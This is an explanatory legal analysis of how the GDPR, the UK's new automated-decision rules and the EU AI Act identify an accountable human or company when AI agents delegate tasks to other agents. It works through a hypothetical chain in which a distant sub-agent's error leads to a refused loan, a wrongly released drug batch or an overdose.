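# How legal definitions of the accountable human hold up when AI agents delegate to other agents

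## The accountable person in law, and what an agent chain is

Many laws assume that a serious decision has an accountable human, the natural person who, under a given rule, must answer for the decision or for the process that produced it. This might be the person who approved a medicine, oversees lending or set a dose. AI agents make that person harder to find. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools or other systems, with little human involvement between steps. One agent can hand part of its task to another, which may hand part of it on again, and the resulting sequence is an agent chain. A mistake can then begin inside a company that the people at the start of the chain have never heard of.

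The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, starts from the fact that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. A person has to be liable instead, and the paper uses the term "liability gap" for cases where no person is. It adds that such gaps are not unique to AI, since people also cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable, and that whether a gap needs filling depends on what the liability was meant to achieve.

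### Whom a rule can name

A natural person is a human being. A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as able to hold duties. Claimants can sue either, and either can commit at least some crimes, but lawmakers have different reasons for naming one or the other.

A company usually has more money than its staff, can buy insurance and continues to exist when employees leave. It may also be the only party able to change the system that caused the harm. European product liability rules, as the Law Commission explains, place the burden partly on whoever in the supply chain can best reduce the harm and insure against it, which is normally a business. But a company cannot go to prison, and it acts only through people. Some rules therefore make the holder of an office accountable, such as a senior manager in a bank. This identifies one person before anything goes wrong,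 and the duty passes to that person's successor. Other rules make the signatory of a document accountable. A signature links one person to one document at one moment and provides evidence of that link. The same decision can involve a company that pays, a manager who oversees and an employee who signed.

### Four things called responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several relations that a court would treat separately. One is a duty to act, whether by checking, supervising, keeping records or stopping a process. This duty applies before any harm occurs, and a person can breach it even if none follows. When many suppliers contribute to a system, it can be hard to tell who owes such a duty to whom. The Law Commission describes a hypothetical healthcare provider that uses diagnostic software from a contractor. The contractor built the software on another company's AI model and tuned it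 with data that a specialist firm helped to prepare. The provider probably owes the patient a duty of care. It is much less clear whether the data firm or the model's developer owes one, although either may have had more influence over any fault.

Liability to pay concerns who bears the cost once harm has happened. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by a team of barristers and other experts, addresses this question for unintended harm. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement finds existing grounds such as contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation largely sufficient. Parties can also shift this liability by agreement, through indemnities and insurance.

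Personal culpability, meaning blame for what a particular person knew, intended or unreasonably risked, is much harder to transfer to someone else. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements sell better. No employee reads the messages. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly, but a company generally commits such a crime only if a court can attribute to it the acts and state of mind of a natural person. Here there may be no such state of mind, and so no crime, though investors who lost money because of the false statements might still have a civil claim.

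Accountability can also include a duty to explain. A public authority that must give reasons has to show why it made a decision and which factors it considered, well enough for the affected person to judge whether to challenge it. The Law Commission notes that an official can be asked whether an applicant's hair colour influenced a visa decision, while the workings of an AI system may not reveal the answer. A person can owe an explanation even if they are not to blame, and paying compensation does not depend on being able to give one.

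Delegation between people has always spread these relations across several parties. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describes delegation as an organisational relation that redistributes responsibility without abolishing it. The person who delegates gains someone else's expertise and loses some control, but keeps the power to supervise and revise. Agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another, developed around the same arrangement.

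### How one agent hands work to another

"Agent" is more a technical word than a legal one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act does not define it. The paper identifies agents by what they do: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things in the world (send an email, make a payment) and adjust the plan based on the results. It adds that the supplier of the underlying AI model, the supplier of the agent and the organisation using it may be three separate legal entities. Even a single agent can therefore present what writers on accountability call the problem of many hands.

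In a chain, the orchestrator is the agent that receives the goal from a human, divides the work and acts on the results. A sub-agent is an agent that receives its task from another agent. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four UK regulators, gives the example of a travel system in which a supervising agent waits for the accommodation-booking agents to finish before it starts the flight-booking agents. It also reports that the insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents that work together on each claim for spoiled food.

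Agents from different companies need a common format for such hand-overs. One is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations support. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the format to four objects. An agent card gives an agent's identity, its capabilities and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work that has its own identifier and status. A message contains text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is a task's output.

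Agents pass the goal and the data down the chain in messages, and the goal usually gets narrower at each step. An orchestrator may have the goal of deciding a loan application, while an agent two steps below it only has to sort a list of bank transactions into categories. The request it receives may not show that somebody's loan depends on the result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) raise a concern about this distance from the original goal. Current models tend to carry out any instruction that does not trip a safety filter, so each agent in a long chain can pass along a small misunderstanding without questioning it.

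Agents also pass permissions down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on only the access that the sub-task requires, so that one compromised agent at the end of the chain cannot endanger the rest. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats each hand-over as a contractual relation and adds further limits, including a maximum chain length and approval by several principals. A permission does not settle who is accountable for its use. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent's right to trade expires at the second time, but Alice's ownership has no set end date.

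An agent that delegates a task gets back little more than the result. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client agent receives a card, a task identifier and status reports, but never the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A digital signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it, but not whether the company behind it deserves trust. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, adds that when a request passes from one agent to another and then to various tools, each layer keeps its own records.

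Tomašev and colleagues want an agent that delegates work to send back a signed report along with the result. Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B to C. A has no contract with C and often cannot watch it, so B would check C's work and report on it to A. A would in effect monitor how well B monitors C. The paper's sample report records a completed sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and 5 GPU-hours used. Such a report might help to show who did what, but it would hardly reveal that one figure in the work was wrong. If A suffers a loss, A claims against B, and B claims against C. This is a sensible way to settle liability to pay, but it does much less to establish culpability, because a contract cannot give anyone knowledge they did not have.

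A chain can also stop and ask for a human. Under A2A, an agent that lacks a credential or an approval can suspend its task, and the request can be passed from agent to agent until it reaches a person. This works only if some agent recognizes that it needs approval. An agent that has made a mistake without detecting it will normally report the task as complete.

### The worked chain

The following chain is hypothetical but does not depend on speculative technology. The DRCF calls an agent an "operator" if it handles a bounded workflow from end to end once a human has authorised it. In March 2026, the DRCF placed most practical deployments at that level or the one below.

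1. An employee of firm F gives a goal to an orchestrator that F bought from a vendor.
2. The orchestrator divides the work and passes one task, with data and permissions, to a sub-agent that company G runs.
3. G's sub-agent calls another sub-agent, which company K runs. F has no contract with K.
4. K's sub-agent makes an error. Its answer has the right format and carries no warning.
5. G's sub-agent builds the answer into its own result and returns that to the orchestrator.
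6. The orchestrator acts on the result within seconds, and no human reviews it first.

The same six steps can take place in very different businesses.

| | Refused loan | Released batch | Changed dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm F | A bank | A drug manufacturer | A hospital |
| Goal from the employee | Decide today's loan applications under the bank's policy | Review finished batches and release those that meet the specification | Keep infusion doses in line with patients' latest measurements |
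| Task of G's sub-agent | Estimate what the applicant can afford | Compare laboratory results with the limits | Calculate the new dose |
| Error of K's sub-agent | Sorts a regular salary under one-off transfers | Reads an impurity of 0.31% as 0.031%, against a limit of 0.2% | Reads a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms |
| Action of the orchestrator | Refuses the loan and notifies the applicant | Marks the batch as released for shipment | More than doubles the dose on the pump |

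The settings differ in how much of an error can be undone once someone discovers it. The bank can reopen an application, and the manufacturer can recall a batch if patients have not yet taken the medicine, but nobody can take back a drug that has already entered a patient's bloodstream. The worked chain lacks the "liability firebreak" that Tomašev and colleagues propose for chains like these, a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or halt and ask the human for fresh authority.

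### Four questions, and a lawyer who delegates

Four questions show whether a legal definition of the accountable human still does its job when work passes through a chain:

1. Is a natural person named?
2. Does the rule still reach them when a distant sub-agent erred?
3. Could they have known and intervened?
4. Can records prove it?

They are easiest to see in a chain made up only of people. Suppose a lawyer asks a junior colleague to find cases supporting a written argument she has to file in court. The junior passes part of the search to a freelance researcher whom the lawyer has never met. The researcher supplies a case that does not exist, the junior copies it into the draft, and the lawyer signs and files the document.

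The lawyer who puts a case before the court is an identifiable human being with a duty not to mislead it. The Law Commission, writing about lawyers who filed fictitious cases produced by an AI system, states that a lawyer is responsible for the content of her own statements however they came about. Because the rule applies to the statement itself, it makes no difference how many people stood between her and the mistake. A lawyer who files such cases will almost certainly have breached her professional obligations. Her client may have a claim in negligence, and in a serious case she might face proceedings for contempt of court, where her own state of mind would matter far more.

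On the third question, the lawyer had four days to check, and looking up a case takes a few minutes. The answer depends on the kind of error. If the researcher had misreported an interview with a witness who then died, reasonable checking might not have exposed the mistake, but the lawyer would still answer for what she filed. A rule can therefore hold someone accountable who had no real chance to prevent the harm.

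Answering the fourth question takes evidence of three things. The signed filing proves whose statement it was. The emails between the lawyer, the junior and the freelancer show where the false case entered. Only a note, a search history or somebody's memory could show whether anyone looked the case up. If the lawyer had given her instructions by telephone and the junior had thrown away the freelancer's list, the court would still know who was accountable for the filing, but it might never learn how the false case got there.

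## GDPR Article 22: the controller and the human who can intervene

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, restricts decisions about people in which no human takes part. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically, so the refused loan in the worked chain is close to what the legislators had in mind. Article 22 gives the person affected, here the loan applicant, certain rights, and whoever has to honour those rights is accountable for the decision.

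### The conditions and the exceptions

The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling on credit scores by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency concerned. The Court explained that Article 22 applies only where three conditions hold. There must be a decision, and it must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (the automated evaluation of, for example, a person's finances, health or reliability). The decision must also have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

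The Court held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person invokes it, even though it is worded as a right "not to be subject to" them. A company may fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract between the person and a controller, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership. A bank statement can reveal both, through a payment to a clinic or a monthly union fee.

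Article 22 mentions the human who intervenes only in the phrase "human intervention on the part of the controller". It does not give this person a title, rank or qualification. The bank does not have to tell anyone who the person will be, and it could be a different employee every day. The bank has the duty to provide the intervention, and the employee who carries it out reviews a refusal that someone or something else produced.

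### Who carries the duties

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a controller is the party that decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor is a party that handles them for the controller. Either can be a natural person, such as a doctor in sole practice, but when a bank processes data for its lending, the bank is the controller, whichever employee set up the processing. In its *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment of December 2023, the CJEU ruled that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR without first attributing the breach to an identified natural person, though it must still show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Many organisations must also appoint a data protection officer, who is a named contact, but this officer advises and monitors and is not personally responsible for the organisation's breaches.

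The GDPR does not name an accountable human, and the CJEU has made clear that it can be enforced without one. It does have a fairly detailed scheme for chains of companies. If two parties jointly decide the purposes and means of processing, Article 26 makes them joint controllers. They must agree who does what, but the person affected can exercise their rights against either. Article 28 governs processors. A processor acts on the controller's documented instructions and may bring in another processor, usually called a sub-processor, only with the controller's written authorisation, which can be general. The processor must pass on the same data protection duties to the sub-processor by contract, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them. A processor that starts to decide purposes and means counts as a controller for that processing.

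Under Article 82, a person who has suffered damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim full compensation from any controller or processor responsible for it, and that party can then recover the others' shares. A processor is liable only if it has broken a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors or has departed from the controller's lawful instructions. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

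### When a human's involvement counts

Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in a decision before it is made, because the decision is then not "solely" automated. If nobody does, and one of the article's exceptions covers the decision, a human may have to review it afterwards. A company therefore has a reason to involve an employee early, even one who contributes very little.

European data protection authorities anticipated that human review could be a token gesture. Under the guidelines they adopted in 2018 as the Article 29 Working Party, the forerunner of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), such a review is insufficient. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

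The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test on 4 April 2023 in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed and concluded that the employees' part in the decisions was hardly more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and the drivers had never been able to speak to them. In the Ola case, the court treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions that the company had to explain. The Uber ruling is especially useful for agent chains because real employees at a known office had looked at the files, but this did not help Uber when it could not prove that they had influenced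 the decisions.

In the worked chain, the bank's employee tells the orchestrator to decide the day's applications. This is a human act, but it covers the whole batch, and the employee knows nothing about any particular applicant, so it seems unlikely to count as involvement in one refusal. If the bank added a reviewer who saw only each proposed refusal and G's estimate of what the applicant could afford, that reviewer might have full authority to change the outcome and years of experience in lending, and would still lack the relevant data. The estimate is low because K's sub-agent filed a salary under one-off transfers. A reviewer who opened the bank statement would probably notice the same employer paying in a similar amount every month, but would have no reason to open it from the estimate alone. For a meaningful review, the reviewer needs access to what the earlier agents worked from,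 and time to read it. Experiments would have to test whether reviewers catch such errors even then.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA supplies banks and other firms with scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and requested that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority in October 2018, but the authority rejected her complaint. She went to court, and the court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

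The CJEU held that the credit score was itself a "decision" under Article 22, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The CJEU therefore reasoned that the score played a determining role and significantly affected the applicant. It read the word "decision" as broad enough to include the result of such a calculation.

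The Court then reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, the agency would escape Article 22, although its automated process had in practice determined the outcome. The borrower could not demand an explanation of the logic from the agency, which would have made no decision, or get one from the bank, which generally would not have that information. The Court saw this as a gap in legal protection, with a risk that companies would circumvent the article by splitting the process between them.

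Lawyers saw at once that the ruling moved duties up the supply chain. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, observed that the scoring agency must comply with Article 22 as well as the lender. Bristows, a London law firm, pointed out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling extends to service providers that generate a score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, was more reserved. It found it less clear that a score is a decision, and noted how far the Court had relied on the German court's description of the lender's practice. That reservation matters in an agent chain because a company that sells scores may not know how strongly each customer relies on them, even though its legal position depends on it.

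### Running the refused loan through the text

Article 22 is easy to apply to the refusal itself. The orchestrator acts for the bank without human review, so the bank is the controller of a solely automated decision with a significant effect. Unless an exception applies, the bank has broken Article 22, and would have done so even if K's sub-agent had categorised every transaction correctly. If one does apply, the bank must still provide a human who can reconsider the refusal.

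The positions of G and K depend on facts that the six steps leave open.

| Company and output | Likely role under the GDPR | Is the output a "decision" after SCHUFA? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank F: refuses the loan | Controller | Yes, without any need for SCHUFA |
| G: estimates what the applicant can afford | Processor for F, or a controller if it runs its own scoring business | Plausible for a controller if F refuses nearly everyone with a low estimate |
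| K: files the salary under one-off transfers | Sub-processor, or a controller if it uses the data for its own purposes | Doubtful, unless such a label normally settles the estimate by itself |

K is most naturally a sub-processor, since it sorts the transactions as G requests. This assumes that F has authorised G to bring in others and that G has a suitable contract with K. An agent that picks a service from a directory mid-task may have neither. The EDPB said in an October 2024 opinion that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however long the chain. A bank that learns of K's existence only after a complaint does not meet that standard.

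K would be a controller if it kept the transactions to train its own model or to build profiles that it sells. Its role may also vary from one request to the next. Navaie, a professor of intelligent networks writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that a plugin can act as a processor on one call and determine purposes and means on the next. Navaie recommends a registry that works out each party's role while the agent is running. This would preserve evidence of who did what, but a registry label cannot settle a company's role, because the legal test depends on what the company actually decided.

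K could also be neither. If it only licenses software that G runs on its own machines, K handles no personal data. The same might be true if G removed everything that could identify the applicant. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the CJEU accepted that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. This would be hard to do with bank transactions, since an employer, a landlord and a few regular shops can be enough to single somebody out.

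These distinctions affect who pays. The bank is responsible for the accuracy of the data it uses, and must be able to show that it took every reasonable step to correct any errors. If it did not take those steps, the applicant can claim from the bank. A claim against K is harder, because a sub-processor that followed its instructions but got the answer wrong may not have broken any of the duties that make processors liable under Article 82. The bank would then have to recover the cost through the chain of contracts between it and K.

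The bank has one possible defence against a fine. In another judgment of December 2023, about a Lithuanian public health centre, the CJEU held that an authority can fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf, except where the processor pursued its own purposes or acted in a way to which the controller could not reasonably be thought to have agreed. A bank might argue this if G had passed statements to K against an express ban. The argument would be hard to make if the bank had given an orchestrator general permission to find whatever help it needed.

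### Does SCHUFA reach several links?

One argument for extending the ruling is its own reasoning. If the bank draws strongly on G's estimate, and G's estimate draws strongly on K's categories, then K's output shaped the refusal in much the way that SCHUFA's score did. The gap in protection would also be larger than it was for OQ. She knew which company had scored her, whereas the loan applicant has probably never heard of K, and the bank and G might not know how K's sub-agent sorts transactions. If responsibility stopped at the first supplier, companies could also avoid it by adding another one.

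But the Court described a situation with three parties and a score that settled nearly every application, which K's categories normally don't do. A single label mattered here because it was wrong, but the judgment looks at how a lender uses scores in general, so one decisive mistake might not be enough. Sorting transactions may not even be profiling if it describes payments without evaluating the person who made them. If K's sorting did count as a decision, the exceptions would also be hard to use. K has no contract with the applicant and no realistic way to get explicit consent, so it could operate lawfully only if a specific law authorised it or if it could rely on the applicant's contract with somebody else. Treating every influential input as a decision would also put services such as text recognition and currency conversion under a prohibition in principle.

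The CJEU's ruling concerned one controller that sent a score to another. If G and K are instead only processors, their work is legally part of the bank's own processing, so the bank already owes the applicant the full set of rights. This weakens the argument that there is a gap in protection, but doesn't defeat it, because the bank may owe an explanation that it is unable to give.

SCHUFA probably applies to G if G sells affordability estimates as its own product and banks routinely follow them. It probably does not apply to K if K returns an ordinary category label. It could well apply to K if K returned a flag reading "no regular income" and G rejected almost everyone with that flag. The CJEU has not yet ruled on a chain of this length.

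An extension would also require each company that made a "decision" to give the applicant access to a human who can intervene. K's employee could correct the category and G's could recalculate the estimate, but only the bank's could grant the loan. The applicant would have more people to turn to, but might still have to approach all of them in the right order.

### What the bank must be able to explain

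The CJEU returned to credit assessments on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found that CK lacked the financial standing for it. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that finding. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind, and the Court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.

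The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the outcome. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. It cannot simply refuse, as SCHUFA did with OQ.

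A good explanation for the refused applicant would be short: the assessment found no regular income, and the bank would have granted the loan with a regular salary of this size. The applicant could spot the mistake immediately, and is better placed to do so than anybody at F, G or K. But the bank can give this explanation only if G's estimate came with its inputs, and agents that use the A2A format do not have to disclose how they reached a result. If the bank has only a final figure, it can say only that the applicant could not afford the loan. The applicant knows this is false but has no way to disprove it.

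Navaie proposes a trace, a durable record of the agent's plan, each tool call, the categories of data it observed or produced, and where the data went. Contracts with outside services would have to require the same level of logging. Such a trace would show that the wrong category came from K. As Uber discovered, proving that a human review was meaningful takes different evidence: who the reviewer was, what they could see, how long they spent, and how often they disagreed with the system. The GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate compliance but does not prescribe either kind of record for an individual decision.

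### Regulators on agents, and the UK's new articles

Data protection authorities have so far fitted agents into the existing roles. In guidance on agentic AI published in February 2026, the Spanish authority, the AEPD, treats an agent as a means of processing data, and the organisation that chooses to use one remains responsible as a controller. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It followed this with enquiries and a call for evidence in October 2026. Both authorities identify a responsible organisation and let it decide which of its employees will supervise the agents. The EU AI Act's separate oversight duties come closer to identifying an individual.

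The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data. For other data, the Act removed the general prohibition, and a controller can usually automate a significant decision if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

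A British bank could therefore run the worked chain without first relying on an EU-style exception, provided the applicant can afterwards reach a human at the bank. The UK articles put the word "meaningful" in the statute, whereas EU law leaves that requirement to guidelines and courts. They also make review after the decision the main safeguard, which depends on the applicant suspecting a mistake and being willing to complain.

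### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The EU may follow part of the way. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The Commission's version would replace the right that opens Article 22 with a statement that a significant decision may be based solely on automated processing only in the three existing cases. The bigger change is that the contract exception would apply even if a human could have taken the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, a controller that relies on this exception has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and a bank that employs loan officers has some difficulty showing that full automation is necessary. The amendment would largely remove that difficulty.

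AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality. AK Europa may be misreading the text, since the proposed phrase "only where" is also the language of a prohibition, and the Court of Justice had already read the current wording as one in SCHUFA. EDRi's warning is easier to support, because with a wider contract exception, fewer banks would need to involve a human before the decision, and applicants would depend on the human who can intervene afterwards.

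The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, pulled back from some of this. In March 2026 EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text appeared to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22. A later draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restored the wording of a right not to be subject to such decisions. But it kept the Commission's point that, for contracts, a controller would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. The draft also added a duty for processors to build data protection into the services they offer, while leaving the controller solely responsible for the purposes and means of processing. That would give G and K a design duty without making them answerable for the refusal.

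AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, a Czech industry association's notice, records that the item came off the Council's agenda at the end of June, after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. Another attempt failed on 7 October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The member states' ambassadors agreed a 179-page mandate on 21 October, and the Council will take that text, not the June draft, into the negotiations. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

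Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Rijo notes that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a final text, the current Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it continue to apply. Neither the Commission's version nor the June draft would require the bank to identify the person who can intervene, or to let that person see what G's and K's agents did.

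## The EU AI Act: provider, deployer and assigned overseer

Under the GDPR, a bank can let any suitable employee reconsider a refused loan. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation modelled on product safety law, requires more preparation. A company that uses a high-risk AI system must assign people with the skills and authority to oversee it. The legal duties and fines still fall on companies.

Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or its intended use can fall within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III. Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, so it clearly covers the system behind the refused loan. The system behind the changed dose qualifies through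 the medical device rules. A system that releases drug batches seems to qualify in neither way, because neither covers the manufacture of medicines. If so, the Act would not require anyone to oversee it.

### Duties for companies, oversight by people

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for professional purposes. Article 3 allows either to be a natural person, such as a self-employed accountant. In the worked chain, the vendor that sold the orchestrator is the provider and bank F is the deployer.

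Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 14(4), the system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
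- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 requires the provider to give the overseer these abilities. It enables the overseer to override a bad decision but does not oblige them to do so.

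The deployer chooses the overseers, who under Article 26(2) must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. In a bank, competence would presumably include knowing enough about lending to recognise an implausible estimate, and training would cover the orchestrator itself. An overseer with authority could reverse a refusal without asking a manager whose targets depend on speed. Support would have to include time and access to the data. Few employees are likely to have all of this, so a bank might combine an experienced credit officer with an engineer. The Act permits that, but if the bank does not divide the work clearly, it may be hard to establish later which of them was overseeing the system when it made a mistake.

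The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support developing that knowledge. Article 26(2) is a separate rule, so a bank could not rely on the softer wording to justify assigning an untrained overseer.

Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. If the vendor's instructions told the bank to check one refusal in ten, a bank that checked none would be in breach. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore probably overstate the problem when they read the two oversight articles as requiring a provider to specify oversight measures but not requiring a deployer to implement them. Their criticism is stronger where the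 instructions are vague, because the deployer's duty to monitor the system depends on those instructions.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online guide to the provision, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border control. Article 12 also requires these systems' logs to identify the people who verified the result. The Act does not require the same for credit decisions.

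### No fine for the overseer

The Act does not penalise the overseer personally. Article 99 tells member states to set penalties for breaches by "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives. An employee who oversees a system for a bank is none of these. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. If F gave the job to an untrained junior, the authority could fine F. If F chose a well-trained person who then ignored an obvious warning, the Act would not penalise that person, although F could dismiss them and other laws might apply. Someone who uses a high-risk system in their own business could be fined, but as the deployer.

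Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. The Act does not itself make the overseer liable, so the blame would have to come from the employer, a professional body or another area of law. The Act also gives an overseer who lacks time or data no express right to refuse the role. It does protect whistleblowers, but this helps only if the overseer is willing to report their employer.

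### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, anyone, including a deployer, takes on the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank could easily do the last by buying a general office assistant and telling it to decide loan applications. The bank would then need to manage risks, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this assessment itself.

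Whether F replaces the vendor as provider depends on what the vendor sold the system for. Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, under which a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that advertised its orchestrator to lenders would therefore remain the provider, whatever its terms of service said.

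If F becomes the provider, the amended Article 25(2) requires the vendor to cooperate, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give F targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the vendor clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use. A bank that ignored the exclusion would then have all the duties of a provider without much of the information it needed to fulfil them, which is reasonable treatment of the bank but does not help the applicant.

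Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are generally exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Nannini and colleagues object that this rule assumes a contract already exists, whereas an agent can pick a tool from a registry while it is running. The Act's preamble encourages such suppliers to cooperate, but nothing compels them to if they have no contract with the provider.

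### One system or several?

The law firm Steptoe reports that the Commission has confirmed that the Act's existing definition of an AI system covers agents, which are not a separate category. The definition describes a system as inferring outputs from inputs with some degree of autonomy, but it gives no rule for where one system ends and the next begins. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an orchestrator with three specialist sub-agents, which could be one system or four, depending on whether the sub-agents are on the market separately or work only as internal components.

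On this test, the refused loan involves several systems. G sells affordability estimates to banks, so its agent is a separate system that evaluates creditworthiness, which makes G the provider of a high-risk system. K's agent only sorts transactions. If K markets it for general bookkeeping, it probably falls outside Annex III. If K markets it for credit assessments, Article 6(3) may still exempt it as a system that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided it does not profile people. The preamble gives the example of a system that classifies incoming documents, which is close to what K's agent does.

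| Company | Likely role in the refused loan | Must it assign an overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the orchestrator | Provider of a high-risk system | No, but it must make oversight possible |
| Bank F | Deployer, or provider if it changed the system's purpose | Yes |
| G: estimates what the applicant can afford | Provider of its own high-risk system | Only if it also counts as the deployer of that system |
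| K: sorts the transactions | Supplier to G, and provider of a system that is probably not high-risk | Probably not |

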